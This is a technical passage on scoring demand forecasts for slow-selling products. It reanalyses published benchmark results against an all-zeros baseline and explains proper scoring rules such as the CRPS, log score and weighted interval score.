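Here $\lfloor\mu\rfloor$ is μ rounded down. For a Poisson distribution, $k\,P(Y=k)=\mu\,P(Y=k-1)$, so all the terms cancel except the last. This leaves the formula given by Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Operators Need Deep Learning to Forecast Shared-Bike Demand Around Metro Stations?*:

$$E|Y-\mu| = \frac{2e^{-\mu}\mu^{\lfloor\mu\rfloor+1}}{\lfloor\mu\rfloor!}$$

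| Mean demand | Expected absolute error of a perfect mean forecast | Error as a share of mean demand | RMSE of the same forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 134% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% | 3.16 |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8% | 10.00 |

Forecasting the true mean μ gives an RMSE of $\sqrt{\mu}$, and no forecast made without knowing the outcome can have a lower one. The corresponding MAE is a lower bound only for mean forecasts, as Pang and colleagues stress, because forecasting the median can give a lower MAE. At a mean of 0.4, forecasting zero gives an MAE of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for forecasting the mean.

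Whether a score is good therefore depends on how fast the product sells. According to Tichy and colleagues, an error of about 70% of mean demand is excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100. They also fitted an artificial forecast to M5 sales so that it would be equally good in every department. In one hobby department, average sales were 0.32 and the MAE was 0.24, or 77% of sales. In one food department, average sales were 2.45 and the MAE was 0.90, or 37%. A manager comparing MAEs would try to improve the food forecasts, and one comparing percentages would try to improve the hobby forecasts, although the two sets of forecasts are equally good.

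A real forecast's error can come fairly close to the error from Poisson noise alone. For bike departures around 336 Shanghai metro stations, a statistical model from Pang and colleagues had a total absolute error of 28.6% of demand on 15-minute counts, compared with 24.0% from Poisson noise. On hourly counts the figures were 18.2% and 12.1%, which left proportionally more room for improvement.

The example item's mean forecast has an error of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a Poisson product with the same mean, because the item's demand is burstier. The Poisson figure suits groceries best, since shoppers mostly buy them one at a time. Tichy and colleagues report that customers at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's buy 87.5% of items singly. The figure doesn't suit bathroom tiles, which sell in large batches or not at all.

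### The case for simple measures

Point measures can score methods that produce no distribution. Croston's method, a standard tool for intermittent demand, separately smooths the sizes of past demands and the gaps between them, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap to estimate mean demand per period. It produces no P90, but its RMSE can be compared with that of any model that outputs a mean. On monthly car-parts data from Türkmen and colleagues, the best neural network had an RMSE of 1.062, 22% lower than the 1.362 of TSB, the best of the Croston-type methods.

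Planners can also interpret these measures directly. If a planner orders the median every day, the MAE is the average number of units left over or short. The P90 loss can't be interpreted this way because it weights leftover units and shortages differently. An older survey, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, judged measures by users' needs as well as statistical criteria, and preferred sMAPE and mean squared error for reporting a method's results. For intermittent demand, only the preference for mean squared error is justified.

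Squared error also exposes bias in the mean, which absolute error can hide. In the study by Pang and colleagues, where 41% of the hourly counts were zero, a neural network and the statistical model had nearly the same MAE, 1.072 and 1.068. But the network's forecasts added up to 76% of actual departures, compared with 96% for the statistical model, and its RMSE was higher, at 1.693 against 1.580. At the quietest stations, the network had the lower MAE, because forecasting too little moves the forecast towards the median.

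Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, therefore recommends squared error for point forecasts and advises reporting bias alongside any MAE or MAPE. Squared error is still noisy for a single slow seller. For the example item, the average difference in squared error between forecasts of 0 and 0.4 takes about 120 days of data to reach two standard errors.

The mean and median also need fewer trajectories than a high quantile. With ten trajectories of the example item, the sample median is correct more than 99% of the time and sampling error in the mean raises the expected RMSE by about 5%, but the sample P90 is correct only 39% of the time.

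These measures leave out most of the distribution, which is their main weakness. The example item's negative binomial distribution and a Poisson with the same mean differ greatly in the upper tail, but Kolassa shows that they have the same best forecasts, 0 under absolute error and 0.4 under squared error. Models that predict these two distributions would therefore tie on MAE and RMSE whatever the demand.

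## Reading P50 and P90 losses when most periods have no demand

A forecast of zero falls short by the whole of demand, so its average quantile loss over a test is

$$\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i,t}L_\rho(y_{it},0)=2\rho\,\bar{y}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is mean demand per product and period. The all-zeros forecast therefore has a P50 loss equal to mean demand and a P90 loss of 1.8 times mean demand.

For many slow sellers, no model can be expected to do better than a forecast of zero. If the probability of no demand, given all the available information, is at least 0.5, the true median is 0. If it is at least 0.9, the true P90 is also 0. All models that forecast zero for a quantile have the same loss at that quantile, whatever the rest of their distributions look like. The example item has no demand on 80% of days. One model might put the probability of no demand at 80% and another at 55%, but both have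 a median of 0, so on any test they have the same P50 loss, which depends only on how much customers bought.

In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) scored an all-zeros forecast alongside other methods on five public data sets. The table shows the all-zeros forecast's loss divided by that of the best non-neural method at each quantile level.

| Data set | Periods without demand | Loss ratio at level 0.5 | Loss ratio at level 0.9 |
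|---|---|---|---|
| RAF (aircraft parts, monthly) | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Car parts, monthly | 80% | 1.01 | 1.55 |
| Online retailer, daily | 74% | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| M5 sample, daily | 61% | 1.14 | 2.14 |
| Auto (car parts, monthly) | 26% | 1.35 | 3.98 |

On three of the five data sets, the best method's P50 loss is within 1% of the loss from forecasting all zeros. For P90 loss, this is true only on RAF, where the all-zeros forecast has a slightly lower loss than the best method. Zero quantiles also affect planners' stock targets. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, one model's 0.7 quantile gave a target of zero for 60.8% of industrial materials.

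### Twelve models and a missing row

*Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* (Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the larger comparisons of P50 and P90 losses on intermittent demand. Its twelve models describe demand as a series of gaps between demands and the sizes of those demands. To simulate a trajectory, a program draws the number of periods until the next demand, then the size of that demand, and repeats.

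Each model has a name in three parts:

- "Static" models keep the average gap and size fixed. "EWMA" models update them with a moving average after each demand, and "RNN" models use a recurrent neural network trained on all the products together.
- "G" stands for a geometric distribution of gaps, which makes demand equally likely in every period. "NB" stands for a negative binomial, which lets the probability depend on the time since the last demand.
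- "Po" or "NB" at the end gives the distribution of sizes, Poisson or negative binomial.

Türkmen and colleagues held out the last six periods of each series, or the last 28 days for M5, and ran every experiment three times with 250 trajectories per forecast. They report an RMSE for the all-zeros forecast but list both of its quantile losses as "N/A".

The quantile losses are still defined for a forecast that puts all its probability on zero, because its median and P90 are both zero. The gap matters because the same researchers had dropped MASE after zero forecasts often scored best on it, and the P50 loss uses the same absolute error.

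Readers can often calculate the missing row themselves. In the appendix to their preprint, Türkmen and colleagues define both losses with the factor 2 and average them over all products and periods, so the formula above applies. The only missing input is mean demand in the test periods. When several models have identical P50 losses, their medians were probably all zero, and if so, the shared loss equals mean demand.

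### Ties on the synthetic data

Türkmen and colleagues first tested three of the models on artificial series. In the "periodic" set, demand occurs every 20 hours and averages five units, so mean demand is 0.25 units an hour by design. They generated the "random" set from the Static G-Po model itself.

| Data set | P50 loss, all three models | P90 loss: Static G-Po | P90 loss: Static NB-NB | P90 loss: RNN NB-NB | 1.8 × P50 loss |
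|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.256 | 0.460 | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.461 |
| Random | 0.418 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.752 |

On the periodic data, the shared P50 loss is close to the designed mean. The P90 loss of Static G-Po matches that of an all-zeros forecast, as expected, because a model with a constant 5% chance of demand has a P90 of 0. The other two models have P90 losses 9% and 10% lower because their negative binomial gaps make demand more likely as the twentieth hour approaches.

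The P50 loss shows none of this progress, although it could have been much lower. A forecaster who knew the schedule would forecast five units in the right hour and zero otherwise, for a P50 loss of about 0.09. The models could not reach that loss because their negative binomial is too spread out. When the average gap is 20 hours, its standard deviation is more than four hours, so it never gives any single hour on this schedule more than a 50% chance of demand.

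On the random data, the network has the lowest P90 loss, at 1.8 times the shared P50 loss. It probably achieved this by forecasting zero everywhere. Static G-Po's P90 loss is 5% higher even though it generated the data, presumably because it had to estimate the rate of demand from limited histories and then sample from the result.

### The real data sets

The next table gives the range of losses across all the models that Türkmen and colleagues tested on each real data set. The last two columns are inferences because the published tables don't give mean demand in the test periods.

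| Data set | P50 losses | P90 losses | Inferred all-zeros P50 loss | Inferred all-zeros P90 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Parts (2,503 parts, 51 months) | 0.385 to 0.750 | 0.447 to 0.800 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Auto (1,227 parts, 24 months) | 2.109 to 2.503 | 1.521 to 2.277 | – | – |
| RAF (5,000 parts, 84 months) | 1.277 to 1.339 | 2.354 to 3.299 | 1.28 | 2.30 |
| UCI (1,381 retail items, 90 days) | 2.039 to 2.120 | 2.870 to 3.249 | 2.06 | 3.71 |
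| M5 (30,490 series, up to 1,913 days) | 0.968 to 1.384 | 0.638 to 1.550 | – | – |

On RAF, all four networks have a P50 loss of 1.277 or 1.278, which suggests that mean demand in the test months was close to that. An all-zeros forecast would then have a P90 loss of about 2.30 and beat every model, the best by 2% and the worst by 30%.

This conclusion holds if mean demand was below 1.308, which is the best model's P90 loss divided by 1.8. The mean over all 84 months was about 1.44, but Bai and Chu found a mean of 1.17 for the last twelve months of the same 5,000 parts. They also found directly that forecasting zero gave the lowest loss at level 0.9, though they scaled each part's loss by its past demand.

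A sensible model can lose to a forecast of zero because demand for these parts is rare but large. Suppose a part sells in 8% of months and always in lots of 14, the average size in the RAF data. Its true P90 is 0. Forecasting 0 has an expected loss of 2.02, while forecasting 14 has an expected loss of 2.58. The P90 forecast switches from 0 to 14 when the estimated chance of a sale passes 10%. Such a part has a 29% chance of selling in at least eight of the 78 months before the test, which is enough to push a simple estimate above 10%.

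UCI is less extreme. Three of the four static models tie exactly at a P50 loss of 2.059. If mean demand was also 2.059, an all-zeros forecast would have a P90 loss of 3.71, and the models would beat it by 12% to 23%. The P50 losses are of little use for judging the models here, but the P90 losses are informative.

### When the two losses disagree

Auto has fewer zeros than the other data sets, so most of its medians are positive and both losses are useful for comparing models. The two losses give different rankings. Static NB-NB has the lowest P50 loss of the twelve models (2.109) but the second-highest P90 loss (2.271). Static NB-Po, the same model with Poisson sizes, has a P50 loss of 2.335 and the lowest P90 loss (1.521).

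Such reversals can happen because the two losses measure accuracy at different parts of the distribution. The next table shows four forecasts for an invented product whose demand follows a negative binomial distribution with a mean of four units and size parameter 1.

| Forecast distribution | P50 | P90 | Expected P50 loss | Expected P90 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 3 | 10 | 3.10 | 2.06 |
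| Poisson, mean 4 (too little spread) | 4 | 7 | 3.28 | 2.28 |
| Negative binomial, mean 4, size 0.2 (too much spread) | 0 | 12 | 4.00 | 2.15 |
| Poisson, mean 3 (too low and too little spread) | 3 | 5 | 3.10 | 2.82 |

A model with the right mean but too much spread has a median that is too low and a P90 that is too high. It scores worse than the Poisson with mean 4 on P50 and better on P90. The last forecast has the opposite problem, with a perfect P50 loss and the worst P90 loss of the four. Demand is skewed, so its median is below its mean, and a model that underestimates the mean can match the median by accident.

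The Auto result looks more like this last case. The gap of 0.75 between the two P90 losses could come from either 0.42 more units short per part each month or 3.75 more units left over, and the shortage is more plausible. The RMSE is also consistent with a mean that is too low. It rises from 7.809 with Poisson sizes to 8.465 with negative binomial sizes, which is closer to the 9.618 of an all-zeros forecast. This is still a guess, because Türkmen and colleagues don't report bias.

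They do compare whole families of models with Static G-Po. For models with negative binomial sizes, the average ratio of losses is 0.952 at P50 and 1.083 at P90, so flexible sizes seem to improve the P50 forecasts and worsen the P90 forecasts. But these averages appear to include the networks, which differ from Static G-Po in other ways. A cleaner comparison divides each model's loss by that of the same model with Poisson sizes. The published tables contain 30 such pairs, excluding the tuned networks on M5, and the average ratio is 0.98 at P50 and 1.08 at P90.

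The whole increase at P90 comes from four of those pairs, the static models on Auto and M5, where negative binomial sizes raise the loss by 49% to 97%. The loss ratio averages 1.00 over the other 26 pairs. On RAF, which has the most variable order sizes, the flexible distribution lowers the P90 loss in all six pairs, by 7% to 26%. Something probably went wrong with the four fits, so these results are no reason to avoid flexible sizes in general.

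### The significance test

Türkmen and colleagues used a one-sided t-test to check whether each family's average ratio was below 1. For the EWMA models at P50, the average is 0.983, a gain of under 2%, and the p-value is printed as 0.000. The result depends heavily on what counts as an observation:

| Observations in the test | Number | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Every run of every model on every data set | 60 | 0.0002 |
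| Every model on every data set | 20 | 0.02 |
| One average per data set | 5 | 0.15 |

These p-values come from the published mean losses. Only the first rounds to 0.000, so the test probably treated the three runs as independent. They aren't, because repeating a run changes only the random draws, not the products or test months. Four similar models scored on one data set aren't independent either, so the last row is the fairest, and it gives little evidence of a gain.

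A one-sided test also can't show that a family did worse. The table has a dash beside the P90 ratio of 1.083, so readers can't tell whether the family really did worse or the difference is noise.

The networks' published averages are 0.896 at P50 and 0.945 at P90, and most of the improvement comes from Car Parts. On the other four data sets, the untuned networks' losses average less than 3% below Static G-Po's at P50 and about 1% below at P90.

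### Car Parts and M5, where P90 separates the models

On Car Parts, the networks do about as well at P50 as a forecast of all zeros. Their P50 losses are 0.385 to 0.401, and Bai and Chu found a mean absolute error of 0.387 when they scored all zeros on nearly the same parts over the same six months. The other eight models have P50 losses of 0.663 to 0.750, which is at least 70% worse than the all-zeros forecast.

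The likely reason is that demand was fading. It averaged about 0.51 units a month over the whole history, compared with 0.39 in the test months. The EWMA models update only after a sale, so a part that has stopped selling keeps its old forecast. The static models with negative binomial gaps do better than those with geometric gaps, perhaps because they can make a sale less likely the longer a part goes without one.

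The P90 losses are more favorable to the networks. An all-zeros forecast would have a P90 loss of about 0.70, while the networks' losses range from 0.447 to 0.458, roughly 35% lower. The networks must therefore have given positive P90 forecasts to many of the parts that went on to sell. Of the other eight models, three also beat the all-zeros forecast, with losses of 0.553 to 0.638, and five do worse, with losses of 0.713 to 0.800.

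M5 has more fast sellers and far more data per series. All four EWMA models have P90 losses between 0.661 and 0.667, while the static models range from 0.730 to 1.550. Adapting to recent sales clearly lowers the loss here. The all-zeros forecast would do much worse, with a P90 loss of 2.03 at the whole data set's average of about 1.13 units sold a day.

M5 was also the only data set on which Türkmen and colleagues tuned the networks' settings. Tuning reduced the networks' P90 losses to between 0.638 and 0.647, the lowest of which was about 3% below the best EWMA model's. The networks' lowest P50 loss, 0.968, was 5% below the best EWMA model's.

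### Higher quantiles and TweedieGP

A model must forecast a positive value when the quantile level is above the share of zeros. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025) scored forecasts for about 40,000 intermittent series at levels 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*. They skipped lower levels because nearly all models forecast zero there.

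Their main model, TweedieGP, has two parts. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, represents the unobserved level of demand over time. A Tweedie distribution then turns that level into demand. It is the distribution of a total made up of a Poisson number of orders, each with a gamma-distributed size, so it combines a lump of probability at zero with a long upper tail. With mean μ, its variance and probability of zero are

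$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\phi\mu^{p},\qquad P(Y=0)=\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^{2-p}}{\phi(2-p)}\right)$$

where φ controls the spread and the power $p$ lies between 1 and 2. Damato and colleagues fitted a separate model to each series and drew 50,000 samples per forecast. They also tested a version with a negative binomial, NegBinGP.

The next table gives their results on RAF for five of the six methods. They divided each product's loss by the loss of its own historical quantile on the training data. WSS resamples past demands, and iETS is a form of exponential smoothing for intermittent series.

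| Method | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| WSS | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 2.21 |
| iETS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 3.72 |
| NegBinGP | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 2.21 |
| TweedieGP | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 2.09 |

The identical scores at 0.5 don't measure how good the methods are. When the forecast and the historical quantile are both zero, the scaled loss is mean demand in the test data divided by mean demand in the training data. Scores differ between methods only from level 0.9 upwards. iETS has the lowest loss at 0.9 but the highest at 0.99, where its loss is 78% above TweedieGP's. P90 loss would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a method to set stock at the 0.99 quantile.

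At level 0.99, TweedieGP is best or tied for best on four of the five data sets. It beats NegBinGP by 5% to 7% on three data sets, ties it on M5, and is 4% worse on Auto. *fable.intermittent* (2026) cites this study and a 2026 follow-up as evidence that the Tweedie forecasts the highest quantiles better than both the negative binomial and a hurdle version of it.

TweedieGP is also a stronger baseline for neural networks than those Türkmen and colleagues used. Bai and Chu compared it with DeepAR on car parts, updating the forecasts each month, and DeepAR's loss at level 0.9 was 4% higher.

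Scoring at high quantile levels also shows the weakness of the all-zeros forecast. Its expected loss rises in proportion to the level, while the loss of a good forecast falls towards zero as the level approaches 1. On the RAF data, Bai and Chu found that the loss from forecasting zero was 10% above the best method's at level 0.95, 48% above at 0.975 and more than twice as high at 0.99. On the car parts data, it was already twice as high at 0.95.

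But high quantiles are hard to estimate and test. With 250 trajectories, the 0.99 quantile is the third-largest count, so a few unusual draws can change it a lot. Short histories also make it hard to estimate. On Auto, with 18 months of training data, the historical 0.99 quantile has a scaled loss of 4.32, compared with 2.56 for TweedieGP. In a six-month test of one product, if months are independent, there is at least a 94% chance that demand stays at or below the true 0.99 quantile in every month. Only a test over many products or periods can show whether a 0.99 quantile forecast is too low.

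### Making the losses informative

The easiest remedy is to include a row for the all-zeros forecast in the results tables. Its P50 loss is mean demand in the test periods, and its P90 loss is 1.8 times that mean, so neither requires a model. With that row, readers of Türkmen and colleagues would have seen that the networks' P50 loss on Car Parts was no better than that of the all-zeros forecast. A paper that omits the row can at least report mean demand in the test periods so that readers can calculate these losses.

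Scoring lead-time totals also helps, because a longer span is less likely to have no demand. If a part has no demand in 92% of months and the months are independent, the chance of no demand is 85% over two months, so the P90 of a two-month total is positive. Over nine months the chance falls to 47%, so the median is positive too. For the example item, whose daily median is 0, a total over four days is enough to have a positive median.

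The right span for totaling demand is the one a stock order must cover, even if a longer span would separate the models better. Longer spans also leave fewer results to average, because a year of test data contains six separate two-month totals but only one complete nine-month total. If the P90 of the relevant total is still 0, using a higher quantile level is better than lengthening the span.

A third remedy is to group products by their share of zeros and report each group separately:

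| Share of periods without demand | True median | True P90 | Losses that can reward a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Positive | Positive | P50 and P90 |
| 50% to 90% | 0 | Positive | P90 |
| 90% or more | 0 | 0 | Neither, so use a higher level or a longer total |

The table assumes a constant chance of demand, but a product with a strong season can have a positive median in its busy months even if it sells nothing for most of the year. The grouping should use the history from before the test, because grouping products by their sales during the test would select them by the outcome.

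If the P50 loss isn't split by product group, it understates improvements on products with a nonzero median. Suppose products with a median of 0 account for 60% of the total P50 loss, and a new model lowers the loss on all other products by 20%. The overall P50 loss falls by only 8%, and a reader can't tell whether the model is slightly better on every product or much better where improvement was possible.

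## Scoring and checking the whole forecast distribution

P50 and P90 losses test a forecast distribution at only two points, so they can't distinguish the example item's negative binomial distribution from a Poisson with the same mean, the pair that Kolassa uses. Both distributions have the same P50 and P90, but demand above three units is 34 times as likely under the negative binomial (0.026 against 0.00078). A score must use more of the distribution to tell them apart.

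### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule $S(F,y)$ turns a forecast distribution $F$ and the demand $y$ that followed into a number, with lower numbers better here. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, call a rule proper if forecasting the true distribution $G$ gives the best expected score:

$$E_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\le E_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for every } F$$

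The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F=G$. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs under a proper rule, and doing so worsens it under a strictly proper one.

A reasonable-looking score can fail this test. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes one that the FluSight influenza forecasting challenge used until its 2018/2019 edition. It took the logarithm of the total probability that a forecast gave to the outcome and its near neighbours, so near misses earned credit. Suppose a shop applied this score to the example item with a tolerance of one unit. A forecaster could move all the probability of zero demand to one unit. The score would improve on days with a demand of 2 and stay the same on all other days. The best-scoring forecast would therefore give zero demand no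 probability, even though the product sells nothing on 80% of days.

The sum of the P50 and P90 losses is proper, because the true median minimises the expected P50 loss and the true 90th percentile minimises the expected P90 loss. It isn't strictly proper, since the Poisson has the same expected loss as the true distribution for the example item.

### The CRPS for counts

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the forecast probability at every count. For whole-number demand it is

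$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\bigl(F(k)-\mathbf 1\{y\le k\}\bigr)^2$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le k\}$ is 1 if demand was $k$ or less and 0 otherwise. Some sources, such as *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), call this version the ranked probability score. Each term is the squared error of a probability forecast for a yes-or-no event, that demand is at most $k$.

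On a day without demand, the example item's distribution has a CRPS of $0.197^2+0.090^2+0.047^2+\dots=0.050$. On a day when demand is three, it is $0.803^2+0.910^2+0.953^2$ plus a small remainder, or 2.38. CRPS is measured in units of product, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number. The all-zeros forecast therefore has an expected CRPS equal to mean demand, which is 0.40 for this item.

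If the true distribution is $G$, the expected squared error at each $k$ splits into two parts:

$$E\,\text{CRPS}(F,Y)=\sum_k G(k)\,(1-G(k))+\sum_k (F(k)-G(k))^2$$

The first sum is the score of a perfect forecast, which is 0.350 for the example item. The second sum is zero only if $F$ and $G$ agree at every count, so the CRPS is strictly proper, provided mean demand is finite. The table gives the second sum for the Poisson forecast.

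| Count k | True G(k) | Poisson F(k) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.803 | 0.670 | 0.01754 |
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.00082 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.992 | 0.00156 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.00066 |
| 4 or more | | | 0.00036 |

The gaps add up to 0.021, so the Poisson has an expected CRPS of 0.371, about 6% worse than the true distribution. Most of this penalty (84%) comes from the error in the chance of zero demand, which is 67% under the Poisson instead of 80%. The upper tail, where the two distributions differ by a factor of 34, contributes very little.

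### The log score

The log score depends only on the probability $p_y$ that the forecast gave to the demand that occurred:

$$\text{LogS}(F,y)=-\log p_y$$

The log score is also strictly proper, but it responds to different errors. Lower is better here, while Bracher and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so higher is better in their version. For the example item, the expected log score is 0.772 for the true distribution and 0.989 for the Poisson. Days with demand above three make up under 3% of the total but account for 73% of this difference, because the Poisson gave them almost no probability.

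The last column of the next table shows how much data is needed to tell the two forecasts apart, using the same two-standard-error rule and assuming independent days.

| Score | True distribution | Poisson | Days to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 loss | 0.400 | 0.400 | Never |
| P90 loss | 0.525 | 0.525 | Never |
| CRPS | 0.350 | 0.371 | 74 |
| Log score | 0.772 | 0.989 | 141 |

The log score has a much larger gap, but it needs almost twice as many days because most of that gap depends on rare large demands.

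The log score and the CRPS can also rank forecasts differently when the outcome is far from what was predicted. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts, one with mean 60 and size parameter 4 and the other with mean 80 and size parameter 10. If the outcome is 190, the first forecast gets the better log score because it is more spread out and gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on an approximation to the CRPS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because most of its probability lies closer to 190. They argue that the distance between forecast and outcome matters for decisions such as how many hospital beds to prepare, since the second forecast would have led to more beds. The log score may suit cases where a single badly wrong forecast has serious consequences.

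Point measures have the same blind spot on car-parts data as on the invented pair. Snyder and colleagues scored one-month-ahead forecasts for 1,046 parts that sold in at least ten of 51 months. The table shows improvements over a Poisson with a fixed mean, measured as 100 times the difference in logarithms, which is close to a percentage when small. The log score column compares the likelihoods themselves.

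| Forecast | Log score | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, fixed mean | 14.5 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Negative binomial, mean updated by smoothing | 20.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| All zeros | −∞ | 10.0 | 68.4 |

The fixed negative binomial and fixed Poisson forecasts have the same MASE because they have the same mean, but the CRPS and log score favour the negative binomial. The all-zeros forecast has the best MASE by a wide margin. It also beats the fixed Poisson on the CRPS, so scoring the whole distribution doesn't guarantee that a useless forecast ranks last. Only the log score rules out the all-zeros forecast, because a single sale makes that forecast's score infinitely bad.

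### Quantile grids and the weighted interval score

The CRPS is also the quantile loss averaged over every level between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_0^1 L_\rho(y,q_\rho)\,d\rho$$

where $q_\rho$ is the forecast quantile at level ρ and $L_\rho$ includes the factor 2. For counts the proof is short. If demand exceeds the quantile, the loss is 2ρ for each whole number $k$ from $q_\rho$ up to $y-1$. A given $k$ below $y$ is in that range exactly when ρ is at most $F(k)$, so over all levels it contributes

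$$\int_0^{F(k)}2\rho\,d\rho=F(k)^2$$

By the same argument, each $k$ at or above $y$ contributes $(1-F(k))^2$. These are the terms of the CRPS.

If a model outputs only some quantiles, averaging its losses over those levels therefore approximates the CRPS. The choice of levels matters a good deal when most quantiles are zero. The next table compares the exact expected CRPS for the example item with two approximations. The first uses levels 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, as fev-bench does. The second uses the 23 levels of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which are 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99.

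| Forecast | Exact CRPS | Nine levels | 23 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.350 | 0.378 | 0.320 |
| Poisson, mean 0.4 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.341 |
| All zeros | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

On the nine quantile levels, the Poisson forecast scores slightly worse than the all-zeros forecast, although its exact CRPS is 7% better. The grid has no levels above 0.9, where a forecast of zero is penalized most. Anyone using a leaderboard's approximate CRPS to judge forecasts of slow sellers therefore needs to check which levels it uses.

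Epidemiologists use the same average under another name, the weighted interval score (WIS). It starts from central prediction intervals. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain a share $1-\alpha$ of outcomes, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}$$

The first term is the width of the interval, and the other two penalise outcomes that fall outside it. With $K$ intervals and a median $m$, Bracher and colleagues define

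$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The example item's 80% interval runs from 0 to 1. If demand is three, the interval score is 1 + 10 × 2 = 21, and the WIS from this interval and the median is (1.5 + 2.1)/1.5 = 2.4. The quantile losses at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.6, 3 and 3.6, which also average 2.4. The interval form shows whether a poor score comes from wide intervals or from forecasts that were too high or too low.

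The WIS is proper but not strictly proper, because no finite set of quantiles determines the whole distribution. Bracher and colleagues correctly claim only that it is proper, while Bosse calls it strictly proper. In the example item's forecast, all 23 quantiles are 5 or less. If a forecaster moved all the probability above 5 units to 100 units, mean demand would rise from 0.4 to 1.24, but the quantiles and the WIS would stay the same.

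### Estimating the CRPS from trajectories

With $n$ sampled counts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for a period, the simplest estimate puts the share of samples at or below $k$ in place of $F(k)$. Jordan and colleagues give an equivalent formula:

$$\frac1n\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|$$

The ten sampled counts from earlier (eight zeros, a 1 and a 4) give a score of 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07 if demand is zero. Comparing every pair of samples is slow when $n$ is large, but sorting the samples first avoids the pairwise comparison. For small counts, the sum over $k$ is also easy to compute directly.

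This estimate is too high on average. The double sum includes each sample's distance from itself, which is always zero, so it understates the spread of the forecast. The expected error is half the average distance between two independent draws, divided by $n$. Half the average distance is 0.350 for the example item's distribution and 0.287 for the Poisson, so the estimate penalises the wider forecast more. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that this bias makes the formula reward overconfident forecasts.

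| Trajectories | Expected estimate, true distribution | Expected estimate, Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.399 |
| 100 | 0.353 | 0.373 |
| Unlimited | 0.350 | 0.371 |

With two trajectories, the wrong model gets the better score. With 100, the error is only 1% and hardly matters if both models use the same number of trajectories. Comparing scores based on different numbers of trajectories is riskier. The true distribution scored on ten trajectories, with a score of 0.385, would lose to the Poisson scored on 1,000.

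The correction divides the double sum by $2n(n-1)$ instead of $2n^2$. The result, called the fair CRPS, equals on average the CRPS of the distribution the trajectories came from, for any number of independent trajectories. For the ten sampled counts, it lowers the score from 0.07 to 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the distribution they came from.

The fair CRPS has a weakness that matters for slow sellers. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) points out that if all samples but one equal the observed value, the last one can be anything without affecting the score. On a day without demand, nine samples of 0 and one of 1,000 have a fair CRPS of 0, the same as ten zeros, while the plain estimate gives 10. This does little harm in a test over many days with hundreds of trajectories, but a model trained on the fair score with few samples could exploit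 it. The paper describes a weighted average of the two versions, which gives 0.5 in this example when the fair one has 95% of the weight.

### When no trajectory matches the demand

The obvious estimate of the log score uses the share of trajectories equal to the observed count. If no trajectory has that count, the share is zero and the score is infinite. For the example item, this happens on 1.7% of days with 100 trajectories, even though the model is exactly right. Over a 28-day test with fresh trajectories each day, the chance of at least one infinite score is 39%. With 1,000 trajectories, that chance is still about 5%. At that number, a catalogue of a thousand such products would have about two infinite scores a day.

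Several workarounds create new problems. FluSight replaced any log score worse than −10 with −10, but Bracher and colleagues note that the score is then no longer proper. For forecasts of total demand over the lead time, Snyder and colleagues took a 2% trimmed mean of the log scores to stop a few extreme cases from dominating, but this discards the cases in which a model failed worst. The R package scoringRules fits a smooth curve to the samples and uses its height at the observed value, but Bosse advises against using this for counts.

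The better remedy is to average the model's own probabilities across trajectories, as with the P90 earlier, so that every count has a positive probability. Jordan and colleagues recommend this method, which they call the mixture-of-parameters estimator. It doesn't work for models that output only quantiles or that resample past sales.

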